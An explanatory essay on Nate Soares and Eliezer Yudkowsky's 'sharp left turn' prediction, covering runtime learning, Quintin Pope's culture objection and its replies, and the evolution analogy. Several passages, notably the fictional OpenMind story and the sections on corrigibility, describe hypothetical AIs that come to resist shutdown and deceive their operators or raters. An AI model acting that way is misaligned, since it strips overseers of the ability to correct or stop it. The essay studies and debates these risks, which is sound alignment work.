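# Nate Soares and MIRI on runtime learning and the sharp left turn

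## What did Soares and Yudkowsky predict in 2022?

The sharp left turn is a predicted event in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) in which an AI's abilities begin to work far outside the situations it met in training, but its alignment fails to follow. An AI is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend. Nate Soares named the event in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Shortly before, Eliezer Yudkowsky had made much the same prediction in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with at least the broad competence of a human mind, would kill everyone. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes treats Soares's essay as an elaboration of a point in Yudkowsky's list.

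Both men work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000. Soares is its president, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. MIRI now hosts an edited version of *AGI Ruin* on its website. Its researchers spent years on the theory of safe AGI, and Yudkowsky reports that they tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let its operators shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown itself. By 2025 they were also studying how to slow or stop AI progress, and Jack Clark describes their paper on the technical tools for doing so in *Import AI 421*. That year Yudkowsky and Soares also published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a long online supplement.

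### Training, runtime and generalization

A modern AI model is a large calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer sets them by training the model, usually with gradient descent. A program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error in the output, and works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced that error. It then moves every weight a little in the better direction and repeats the process with the next batch. After enough rounds, the model can do things that no programmer wrote into it.

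Once training ends, the developer typically fixes the weights and releases the model. Runtime is whenever somebody uses the model after that. A model with fixed weights can still improve at a task while it runs, for example by reasoning at length or keeping notes, but the lasting effect is small if nothing carries over to later uses. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the language models of 2024 to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember the distant past but nothing of yesterday's conversation.

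It would be harder to confirm that an AI was safe if it kept learning. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then keeps learning from its users. Some of these users are security researchers with honest reasons to discuss how attackers exploit software. Within six months, the assistant knows more about such attacks than it did when the testers approved it, though nobody intended this.

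A model generalizes when it keeps working in situations unlike those in its training. If it was trained to add three-digit numbers and can also add seven-digit numbers, its arithmetic has generalized. Alignment can generalize too, as when an AI that learned to obey a stop order in a video game also obeys one in a power station. Soares and Yudkowsky expect an AI's capabilities to generalize but not its alignment.

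### Four claims

The prediction combines several independent claims, one of which concerns the breadth of an AI's abilities. Soares guesses that some team will eventually build an AI that masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. He thinks it will probably do this without explicit training for its most skilled feats, and notes that humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection among rocket engineers. Yudkowsky explains such breadth in item 22 of *AGI Ruin* by claiming that complicated thinking machines work because of a relatively simple core structure, which a system that has acquired it can apply to many kinds of problem. He adds in item 11 that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive, so any AI able to build it must have carried its skill over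 from cheaper practice.

Yudkowsky and Soares also both expect the gains to come fast. In item 15 Yudkowsky calls fast capability gains likely. Soares writes of capabilities leaping forward, and considers the objection that a government or other large organization would have a slightly weaker AI first and use it to keep any newcomer in check. He answers that the arrival of humans put a sharp kink in the record of what animals can do, as measured by airspeed, altitude or cargo carried. When critics reply that natural selection was a poor optimizer, or that human gains came from culture in a way AI cannot repeat, he declines to argue further, so the essay gives little support for expecting fast gains. He does say that such gains need not depend on an AI repeatedly redesigning itself. An AI could take a sharp left turn that way, but humans outstripped the other animals with little understanding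 of their own minds and no control over their design.

Both Soares and Yudkowsky predict that an AI's alignment will not keep up with its capabilities. In item 21, Yudkowsky writes, "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Items 10 and 12 describe when he expects this to matter. Developers cannot train an AI by letting it do something lethal and then correcting it, so they must align it under safe conditions and rely on that alignment to hold under dangerous ones. Greater intelligence is itself a large change of conditions, because it gives the AI new ways to act and probably new ways to think. A problem may therefore stay hidden at lower levels of intelligence, or come back after an early patch seemed to have fixed it. Soares says that the leap in capabilities will reveal the AI's alignment as shallow "in the same stroke". He argues that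 many different training tasks teach the same lessons in accurate thinking, but nothing comparable draws the AI's goals toward those of its developers.

Finally, Soares and Yudkowsky predicted that people would have little time to fix problems. Yudkowsky writes in item 15 that a sharp gain in capability would probably break many of the properties that alignment depended on at about the same time. In item 3, he writes that the first failure at a dangerous level of intelligence kills everyone, so there is no second attempt. Soares thinks humanity would probably destroy itself by accident within a few years of having AGIs, unless somebody used one to end the danger. Neither estimates how long the turn itself would take.

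### The OpenMind story

Soares thinks the failure of alignment to generalize underlies two more familiar problems: directing a capable AI at a chosen objective, and keeping it corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction or shutdown. He borrows a test case from Yudkowsky that combines them, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry that exactly takes great ability. Getting the AI to do this rather than something else shows that its makers can direct it, and its stopping afterwards suggests that it is corrigible.

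Soares invents a company, OpenMind, to show how developers could come to believe they had solved these problems. OpenMind trains various AIs in video games and other simulated environments, and easily gets them to pursue objectives that the operators describe in plain English. It trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for shutdown, and stops them from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, as practice in limiting their side effects. It also gives them moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent, and finds that they learn the right answers as readily as they learn anything else. The staff conclude that MIRI's worries were unfounded.

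Then one of the systems takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had earlier trained it to accept shutdown and to stop persuading itself that bad situations were unlikely. Only the second lesson holds up in the new conditions, because seeing bad situations clearly helps the AI pursue almost any goal, while accepting shutdown gets in the way. The AI starts wanting to avoid shutdown and to deceive the operators when deception is useful.

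Soares expects AIs before the turn to do better and better on measures like OpenMind's, and expects the scores to create a false sense of security. He does not suggest that OpenMind was careless or that its results were false. The story's weakness as an argument is that a company whose alignment methods really worked would see the same results. Soares concedes that his view has this inconvenient property, and that sceptics may well remain sceptical until it is too late.

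### What they did not claim

Soares thinks alignment is a "normal problem" of mastering a scientific field, perhaps somewhat harder than physics because intelligence is more complicated, or perhaps somewhat easier because people can look into a working mind by introspection. It is trickier in one way, since people probably have to master the subject before they have spent long working with AGIs. Readers often think he considers alignment extraordinarily hard as a technical matter, which he calls flatly false and ranks among his least favourite misconceptions of his views. He was pessimistic in 2022 mostly because he thought almost nobody was working on the central difficulty, and he did not expect most people to see the need in time.

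Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky said that aligned AI is impossible. Yudkowsky states that nothing on his list is impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that turn out to work. He compares this to the history of neural networks, most of which for decades used a fragile mathematical function, the sigmoid, inside each artificial neuron, before researchers adopted a far simpler one that works much better. He expects the first dangerous AIs to rely on similarly fragile alignment methods, not the simple ones in the textbook.

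Soares and Yudkowsky also set a lower standard for success than critics sometimes suppose. Both would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and Soares calls the pursuit of provable guarantees silly. Their prediction therefore depends on how the field works. They predict that alignment will fail by default with current methods, in the time available and without retries.

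### How much the 2022 texts say about runtime learning

The two founding texts on the sharp left turn only partly support reading it as a theory about AIs that learn while they run, as later writers sometimes do. In item 15 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that humans, late in their rise, "started being programmed a lot more by cultural evolution", and that many assumptions behind their earlier behaviour then broke together. People pick up culture during their lives, outside their genes, so the counterpart for an AI would be learning outside its training. Yudkowsky does not draw that parallel in the item, which is about speed and simultaneous failure. His first item is a weaker example, because AlphaZero was still in training during the day or so of playing against itself that took it past all human knowledge of Go.

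Soares's essay is even vaguer on this point. It does not say whether an AI that needs no explicit training for its best skills already has the general ability in its weights and applies it to a new field, or acquires the skill after training.

Soares is much more explicit in a follow-up a few weeks later, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He argues with imagined versions of other researchers, and warns that he may be misrepresenting the real ones. His imagined Ryan Greenblatt proposes training a second system alongside the AI to report what the AI knows, so that if the AI were contemplating deception, gradient descent could remove the tendency early. Soares replies that the AI's recent gains might not have come from gradient descent, in which case developers may be unable to use it to correct the fault, at least easily or quickly.

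The imagined Vivek Hebbar raises a more general objection. If the developers had a perfect measure of what they wanted, every training step would teach the AI a little about how to act effectively and a little about what to aim for, so enough training would make it both capable and aligned. Soares answers that this assumes all of the AI's gains come from training, whereas he expects many to come from elsewhere. He compares this to modern humans, who get much of their ability from culture and textbooks rather than from their genomes. This is the passage to cite for the runtime mechanism, although even there he does not say what an AI would have in place of textbooks.

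### How the authors restated the prediction in 2025

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same difficulty as a gap between "before" and "after". *A Closer Look at Before and After* explains that developers must align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them, and that the alignment must still hold once it has that power. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a colleague, Bob, would make a safe dictator of a country by first making him mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can still beat him up, so his good conduct is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to close the gap by studying an AI's internal states, but its mind is liable to change considerably as it becomes a superintelligence, so they would have to rely on an untested theory of those changes. This framing keeps the central claim of 2022 and makes the change in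 the AI's situation easier to see, since even an AI that learned nothing new would have different options once it could win.

The speed of AI progress matters less to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument than it did. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they answer the title question with "Probably" but say their argument does not depend on it. It requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans, whether quickly or slowly. The possibility of a sudden jump is now mainly a reason for governments to act early. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), however, Boaz Barak reads the book as implicitly assuming a sharp threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that is not. His reading has some basis, because a single divide between before and after is easiest to picture when the crossing is abrupt.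 A gradual crossing would still leave the problem of untested conditions, though it might give people more warnings.

On learning after training, the supplement goes further than the texts of June 2022. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that weak long-term memory and a lack of continuous learning may be holding AIs back, and that something might "click" once developers fix those deficits. They offer this as a conjecture, one possible missing piece among perhaps a dozen. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they also warn that an AI that began to reflect on its own goals might undo its developers' progress in an afternoon. For example, an AI with a drive resembling human curiosity could decide that it prefers a plain calculation of what new information is worth. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* extends the worry to kindness.

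The story of Sable, the fictional AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses several of these ideas. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Sable's developer finishes training it and then runs it for 16 hours on 200,000 processors, working on mathematical problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. Sable has a long-term memory resembling a human's, and in the book's words "it can learn, and remember what it has learned". Barak places Sable's "awakening", when it develops goals of its own, during this run. *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* says that Yudkowsky and Soares chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones. Memory may not be essential to the plot. AI in Context left it out of its retelling for simplicity, and suggests in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the AI in Context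 retelling* that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to produce a dangerous scenario.

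## How could an AI gain abilities that its training did not shape?

In his 2022 follow-up, Soares says that an AI will gain many of its abilities outside training, much as people owe many of their abilities to culture rather than to their genomes. He thinks an intelligence can gain ability after ability this way without gaining any alignment.

Such gains could also make an AI's thoughts harder to interpret. The imagined Ryan Greenblatt relies on a second system to report what the AI knows. Soares objects that gradient descent may have no easy way to control gains it did not produce, and he also doubts that the second system could keep up with them. He imagines scientists scanning mammal brains throughout evolution. They decode the visual cortex and follow developments as far as the primates, but then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scientists understand little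 of its thoughts about topology. A system that did keep up would itself be a very capable mind, and the developers would have to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn.

### Three routes to new abilities

An AI could acquire abilities that nobody trained into it by transfer, by runtime learning or by redesigning itself.

In transfer, a trained skill carries over to a task that was absent from training. The AI does not change, because the ability was already in its weights. Soares's remark that humans reached the Moon without generations of selection among rocket engineers fits this route. Natural selection had shaped human brains for other purposes, but they were good enough for rocketry.

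In runtime learning, the AI works something out while people are using it and keeps the result. The Moon landing also depended on accumulated learning, since an engineer with a modern brain could not have built the rocket without the physics and metallurgy passed down from earlier generations. The human example therefore mixes the two routes, so it does not show how far either alone would take an AI.

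Soares has in mind "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack. He does not mean self-redesign, in which an AI changes the machinery with which it thinks and learns, or builds a better successor. Byrnes makes the same distinction in the comments on his review. He says that AIs doing AI research would be like early humans breeding cleverer descendants. Humans instead went from stone tools to nuclear weapons over the past 100,000 years with basically the same brains.

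An AI that updates its own weights after release is a borderline case. This counts as runtime learning as long as the procedure for updating the weights stays the same, just as a student's brain changes with study but keeps its design. If the AI rewrote that procedure, it would be redesigning itself. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) says that the learning in such a system would come from code that assembles data and runs gradient descent in a loop. This weakens Soares's answer to Greenblatt a little, because gradient descent would be producing the gains and the developer could in principle add corrections to the same loop. But the developer would no longer choose what the AI learned, which would depend on what it did and encountered.

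Researchers more often try to give models lasting knowledge without changing their weights. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, write that the field largely treats this as a problem of managing context, the text a model can read while it works.

### How an AI could learn while it runs

The simplest way is to keep notes. An AI could write documents to itself, or try many prompts on itself and keep the ones that work best. Its performance would improve without any change to its weights. If the notes improved faster than gradient descent could improve the weights, most of the AI's progress would come from the notes, much as most recent human progress has come from culture.

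A developer could also give the AI a permanent memory. The AI's knowledge might then grow for a long time with little visible effect, until it reached a critical point and the AI became much more capable. Alignment methods that seemed to work before that point could fail after it. Withholding memory might not prevent this, because people act on an AI's output and traces of that output appear in its later inputs. For example, an AI that edits a company's software will later read its own comments in the code.

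Training might also produce a general method of learning. Gradient descent could first give the AI separate rules of thumb for each field, and later replace them with one procedure for learning any field from experience. Training would have shaped the procedure, but not what the AI later learned with it.

Longer or more efficient reasoning could have a similar effect. An AI might read an explanation of how to reason step by step about some subject, and from then on do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it used to need for a day's worth. It could also hand parts of a problem to other AIs that it starts and directs.

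This could happen gradually, or suddenly if one missing skill had been holding back many others. Suppose an AI gets steadily better at chemistry, programming and planning, but loses track of any project after an hour. Its results on long projects will stay poor in all three fields until somebody fixes that fault, and then improve in all three at once. AI researchers call such unused ability an overhang. The missing piece might instead be the AI's understanding of its own situation, including how its training and release work, or a better way to learn from poor data.

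A small version of this already happens when a user puts a few worked examples in a prompt and the model can then do a task it couldn't do without them. But this is closer to transfer than to learning, because the ability was largely in the weights already and the improvement doesn't last beyond the prompt.

How far an AI could get before anyone corrected it depends on which part of its development corresponds to evolution. In 2022, Byrnes had the impression that Soares and Yudkowsky thought it was gradient descent. In this picture, the model thinks, learns and plans for perhaps a billion subjective seconds, or about 32 years, between one gradient descent update to its weights and the next. A sharp left turn could happen during that time.

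Byrnes compares the training of an AGI to what a person learns within one lifetime. On that view, training might include millions of small turns, as the AI learns that objects persist when out of sight, or that it is a program running on a computer. Each turn would almost certainly make the AI more capable and might upset its alignment, but the developer would at least still be running the training when it happened.

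### The objection that culture removed a bottleneck

The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that humans took a sharp left turn but argues that its cause is missing from AI development. Each generation of animals collectively performs many billions of steps of learning, but that learning is lost when the animals die. They pass on only their genes, which natural selection changes slightly in each generation. Humans, however, began to use culture to pass on part of what they had learned. Pope argues that this change caused the sharp left turn, and that human brains did not suddenly become much better at learning.

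Pope gives a rough calculation of how much difference this made. It amounts to multiplying three numbers:

speed of culture relative to evolution = brain updates per generation × share passed on × value of one brain update, measured in evolutionary steps

Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates. If one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives in the culture, that leaves about 120,000, which he rounds to 100,000.

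The calculation assumes that one brain update is worth at least one evolutionary step. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, because the brain is probably the stronger learner, but he does not measure this. If a brain update were worth only a hundred-thousandth of an evolutionary step, culture would advance about as fast as evolution. The estimate therefore only illustrates how large the effect could be.

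If each generation passes on none of what it learns, the product is zero however much it learns. But passing on even one millionth would make culture 1,200 times as fast as evolution, so a modest change in what humans could pass on might have looked like an explosion.

Like an animal without culture, an AI with fixed weights and no memory passes on nothing from its time in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes such models as starting every interaction fresh. But evolution did very little learning of its own, whereas an AI's training does a great deal and stores the results in the weights. Pope therefore thinks developers have already made the change that culture made for humans.

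Giving the AI a memory would let it keep some of what it learns at runtime, but by Pope's reasoning the gain would depend on how much it learned at runtime compared with training. If it learned a tenth as much, keeping all of it would add a tenth to what it learned in training. A jump as large as the human one would require the AI to learn many thousands of times as much at runtime as in training. This assumes that a lesson learned at runtime is worth about the same as one learned in training, and that lessons simply add up.

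Pope doubts that developers would ever allow such an imbalance, because it would be inefficient. One experimental method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner learning process as in its outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all the inner computation. Developers do train each new model from scratch, which resembles the waste that culture ended among humans. But each leading model uses far more computation than the last, so even perfect reuse of the earlier work would add comparatively little.

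Pope says that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to deliberately build an inner learner with a training objective that left out human values. The developer would then have to give this learner billions of times more optimization than the outer process and let it run without supervision. Pope compares this to fitting a car with landmines for hubcaps.

Pope later restated the argument in terms of probability. On Pope's reading, Soares treats the human jump as nearly certain if learning systems in general tend to take sharp left turns and nearly impossible if they do not, which would make the jump strong evidence for that tendency. Pope thinks the jump was nearly certain either way, because culture was going to let humans pass on so much learning that had been wasted. If so, the jump is not evidence for or against a general tendency.

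Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast, because AIs might contribute to AI research or seek out training data that gives them useful new skills. An AI working on bioengineering, for example, could gather and analyse biological data much faster than human scientists do. He expects both routes to produce smaller jumps than culture did, and to leave developers room to experiment on existing systems. He considers the search for new data riskier, because a model's values depend more on its data than on its architecture.

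### Replies to the objection

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, questions whether the inner learner would need billions of times more optimization. He thinks it would only need to be better at the kinds of learning that matter. He also argues that Pope's two routes to fast progress closely resemble culture. AIs that improve AI research are like humans working out how to train other humans, and AIs that seek out data are like parents preparing lessons for their children.

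Pope answers that his conditions applied only to a sharp left turn with the same cause as the human one, and that fast progress is not a sharp left turn unless alignment also fails. This is a fair reading of his essay, but it limits what the essay shows. An AI that learned ten times as fast at runtime as in training would be a serious problem for its developers, even though that ratio is far smaller than the human one.

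Mowshowitz adds that if civilization had developed steadily over millions of years, people would have taken that as evidence against a sharp left turn in AI. He concludes that the actual history must be at least some evidence for one. Pope can avoid this conclusion only if a gradual history was never a real possibility, which requires great confidence in his account of how humans pulled ahead.

Jan Kulveit disputes that account. He says animals pass on learning by several means besides genes, including teaching and imitation. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing. Kulveit thinks this made monkeys well able to copy their parents, yet no explosion followed. He suggests that culture may have mattered because it started a second evolutionary process, in which ideas competed and spread. He also suggests that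 nobody understands the human jump in ability well enough to rule out a similar one in AI.

Pope replies that the other animals' channels for passing on learning are full, so each generation gets a fixed head start, whereas human culture can pass on more and more. He adds that wasted learning was necessary for the human jump but may not have been sufficient. His reply explains why imitation in monkeys did not lead to science, but not why only the human channel kept growing, which was the threshold Kulveit asked about.

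*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on an earlier version of the dispute, gives one possible explanation. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives for about ten copies on average, and at 95% it survives for about twenty. A small improvement in memory or attention can therefore make knowledge last much longer, and the same arithmetic would apply to an AI that relied on its own notes.

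*Continuing the takeoffs debate* mainly examines an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He holds that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for culture, so it was unlikely to find a simple change that might have made them much better at it. Developers, by contrast, continually try to make AI more useful, so they should miss fewer large gains. The essay gives only a 30% probability that developers will always pursue every simple and powerful improvement, and notes that the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*.

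Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope leaves out most of how knowledge grows. According to Byrnes, people make progress by generating and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those without limit. Pope's argument covers how ideas are passed on, which language models do well, but not how people select them or keep building on them. Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who receive no new data but come out knowing more mathematics.

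The share passed on in Pope's calculation measures how much an AI with memory keeps, not whether what it keeps is any good. An AI that could not tell its good ideas from its bad ones would fill its memory with mistakes, so memory alone might achieve little. If it could tell them apart, each good idea would help it find the next, and its gains would compound. Comparing the amount of learning in training and in use would then underestimate how capable the AI could become.

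Pope and Byrnes also disagree about how an AI would do the selecting. In the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope says that an AI can teach itself in any field where it judges answers better than it produces them. It can generate many answers, score them and train on the best, up to the limit of its judgement. Chess and formal mathematics suit this method because a program can check the result. Byrnes replies that human judgement also works in fields with no such check, and improves with practice. He rejects the idea that new data is the main limit on an AI's knowledge, because some scientists have always made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement.

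In January 2025 Byrnes thought that publicly available models did not have the full combination to any significant degree. A person who notices a mistake can make a lasting correction to what they know, and a healthy science removes refuted ideas from its textbooks. A model could correct what it knew only within its current context, or when its developer retrained it. Developers were trying to change that. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed.

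Even if AIs acquire all three ingredients, the change might not be abrupt. One participant in the comments sees no reason why progress in self-directed learning should be more abrupt than progress in anything else, and expects developers to keep relying mainly on ordinary training data while they have enough of it. Another suspects that everything on the internet suddenly becomes much more useful past some threshold of understanding. He doubts that copies of his 12-year-old self would produce much after spending 1,000 subjective years reading the internet, but thinks copies of his 19-year-old self would have some chance of producing something extremely useful.

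Byrnes expects the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and expects people to waste the time.

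## Why would alignment not spread along with abilities?

An AI that kept learning after its release would be less worrying if it kept the goals its developers gave it. In their 2022 texts, Soares and Yudkowsky give several reasons to expect otherwise, which amount to four claims that researchers could test separately. The first is that feedback from the world corrects an AI's mistakes but not its goals. The second is that good reasoning has a common core that does not determine an AI's goal. The third is that what an AI learns at runtime comes with no training signal about goals. The fourth is that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown.

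### The world corrects mistakes but not goals

Yudkowsky writes in item 21 of *AGI Ruin* that "reality hits back" when a belief is wrong. An AI that overestimates the strength of steel will design bridges that collapse, and gradient descent can use such errors to improve its predictions. An AI whose goal matches the developer's in every training case but differs elsewhere gets no such correction. Its training score is perfect, and the difference doesn't make it fail at anything it is trying to do.

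*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the company Goodfire AI, illustrates this with two faults in training data. In the first, the data teaches a model that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with a 2. When the model later relies on such an answer to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, so the model can trace the error and learn to ignore its hunch. In the second, data meant to teach niceness also rewards flattery, and the model comes to value making people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice this desire, but it can judge the desire only by its other desires. It might drop the flattery, drop the niceness, or merge the two into something new.

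One commenter on Ramana Kumar's *Will capabilities generalise more* (2022) objects that training corrects errors in alignment as well as in abilities, because developers also train models on data about people's preferences. Another replies that training corrects a model only for scoring badly, and the score doesn't quite measure what the developers want. Yudkowsky gives two reasons for this mismatch. Human raters make systematic errors, so a model that learned to predict their ratings perfectly would learn the errors too. An AI can also earn a high rating by deceiving the raters.

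A third commenter thinks this misunderstands what a training signal is for. The signal shapes how the AI thinks, but the AI need not pursue the signal itself. If developers penalize an AI whenever they catch it lying, it may simply become less inclined to lie. This is a good reply about training, since developers can supply the correction that the world doesn't, but it is weaker for faults developers don't notice.

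### Good reasoning leaves the goal open

Soares describes good capabilities as an "attractor well", meaning that many different kinds of training lead to them. This happens because the same simple logic underlies what each kind of training teaches, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about sharing out apples. But the AI's goal is a free parameter, which the well doesn't determine.

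The Goodfire essay explains why training finds general ability so easily. Being smarter improves the score on almost any task, so training can make a model more capable even when the developer sets it up badly. A developer who meant to teach a model weather records but loaded Spanish Wikipedia by mistake would still get a more knowledgeable model. Training a model to have a particular goal takes more precision, and the intended goal may not score best. An AI with humanlike empathy might waste effort wondering whether it should be doing ten million calculus problems in a row, and lose out to an AI with some stranger goal that lets it concentrate.

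Good reasoning is compatible with any goal, so reasoning alone won't give a model the goal its developers want, but training still might. Pope expects a model trained to act a certain way in one situation to act similarly in similar situations, and he thinks most alignment methods will keep working as capabilities advance. He compares eight such methods with eleven recent advances and expects none of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the methods. For example, he expects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to keep working when developers change the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data.

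Pope also proposes a test in which researchers could pick one of the methods and one of the advances at random, and measure whether the advance makes the method less effective. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, which a new design could disrupt. The test would be useful, but all eleven advances are fairly ordinary improvements, and Soares's prediction is about a much larger change.

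### Runtime learning has no signal about goals

During training, a developer can score an AI's conduct as well as its skill, but that scoring may have stopped by the time the AI is learning from its own notes and experiments. If the AI writes down a better way to make a drug, the next experiment will test the method, but no experiment will test whether the work has changed what the AI is trying to achieve. This is why it matters that, as Soares points out, an AI's gains may come from somewhere other than gradient descent. According to the Goodfire essay, any mismatch that remains when the trainers' supervision ends will persist by default.

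Of the four claims, this one depends most on what developers choose to do. They could keep rating the AI's conduct while people use it, or retrain it whenever its conduct gets worse. An AI released with good goals would also have no reason to abandon them just because nobody was rating it. For alignment to fail, the goals must have been slightly wrong from the start, or something about the learning must disturb them.

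### Almost any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

Soares and Yudkowsky think better reasoning would itself undermine one part of alignment, the AI's corrigibility, meaning its willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky writes in item 23 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" that "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead," and the same holds for nearly every other task. An AI that gets better at working out how to reach its goal will therefore find more reasons to keep running.

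In item 24 he compares corrigibility training to teaching 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case to a system that has worked out the general rules of arithmetic. The system may give this answer on problems like those in its training, but the exception conflicts with the general rules, so it will probably break when the problems change. He thinks training an AI in a toy setting not to overthrow its operators has the same weakness, because it produces local patches that a superintelligence thinking very different thoughts would almost certainly break.

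Developers could avoid the conflict by building an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, and so needs no correction. Yudkowsky thinks those values are far too complicated to teach on the first try. He adds that people can get confused about how hard alignment is by switching between this approach and building an AI that accepts correction, since each avoids the other's main difficulty.

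The arithmetic comparison is persuasive only if accepting shutdown is an exception to what the AI otherwise wants. An AI that valued staying under its operators' control as an end in itself would make no mistake by letting them switch it off, whereas the answer 555 is false. MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for such an agent is some evidence that the idea is harder to work out than it sounds. But a trained AI might be corrigible in a messier way that no formula captures.

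### Did humans stray from what evolution selected for?

The main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives. Our ape ancestors could not have reasoned about fitness, so natural selection gave them hunger and sexual desire. Humans eventually could reason about it, but they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented contraception. Soares notes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, yet feel no urge to replace their love of good food with calculations about fitness. Yudkowsky stresses that the break between human behaviour and genetic fitness came late. He places farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human abilities, and even farming did not immediately cause the break.

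Kaj Sotala denies that evolution selected for fitness. A breeder who keeps only the palest moths is selecting for paleness, and fitness only measures how strong that selection is. In humans, evolution selected for a mixture of drives, and as Byrnes summarizes Sotala's view, people still have them, including the desire for sweet food and sex. Sotala also considers contraception a poor example, because foragers limited their families by infanticide long before it existed, and children have always needed adults who wanted to keep them alive. He suspects that an AI trained only to care about human values might hold to them more firmly than humans hold to any one of their competing drives.

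Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) and a 2024 essay by Katja Grace also reject the analogy. Byrnes summarizes their case as an argument from results: humans haven't gone extinct, most still want children even though birth rates in most countries are below replacement, and our descendants may one day colonize the universe, which would be a great success for human genes.

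Soares had partly answered this in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (October 2022), which separates two claims. The first is that humans do not literally aim at genetic fitness. He asks the reader to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that serves fitness better, with an adjustment so that they don't become less attractive to mates. Someone who wanted fitness would accept. Most parents would also keep loving their children if the children moved to silicon bodies with no genes.

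His second claim is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way humans care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Soares admits that this is more open to argument. He reasons that two goals can lead to the same actions in ordinary conditions but very different ones at the extremes, and that a powerful AI would push toward the extremes. He agrees with critics that evolution never coherently wanted anything, but this doesn't reassure him, because an AI might regard human wishes as equally incoherent.

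Sotala agrees with Soares that training an AI toward a goal in one setting doesn't guarantee that it will pursue the goal in another. But he disputes the stronger conclusion that human history shows AIs will by default depart catastrophically from the goals they were trained toward. A few generations with contraception are too little evidence to settle that, and they would look very different if humans did go on to fill the galaxy.

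Pope also thinks the comparison fails because ancient and modern humans are separate training runs. A person's brain learns from birth, using its own rewards and prediction errors, and no modern human first learned to live on the ancestral savanna and then moved to a city. Ancient and modern humans are like two copies of one untrained model that developers train on different data. The copies might well behave differently, but that difference would not be evidence of how one trained model behaves in a new setting.

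This is a strong objection to treating contraception as a failure of generalization, but it matters less for an AI that keeps learning at runtime. Such an AI would also learn new lessons in new conditions, including conditions it had created, and would resemble a succession of human generations more than a finished model does.

### Is it easier to judge than to act?

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the reverse of Yudkowsky's thesis. He starts from a passing conjecture in a paper on RLHF that a reward model, which judges answers, usually generalizes better than the model that produces them. Millidge thinks this holds widely because it is easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about. He therefore expects an AI's understanding of what people want to develop ahead of its ability to act.

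Part of Millidge's evidence comes from machine learning. Developers often build a reward model by adding a small component to a large language model, and this works well without much effort. Language models also learn human values with almost no extra effort, because people write about those values constantly. Theoretical results also support his view, since checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one. He sees the same pattern in people. Young children know very well when things aren't going as they want, even in new situations, long before they can do much about it.

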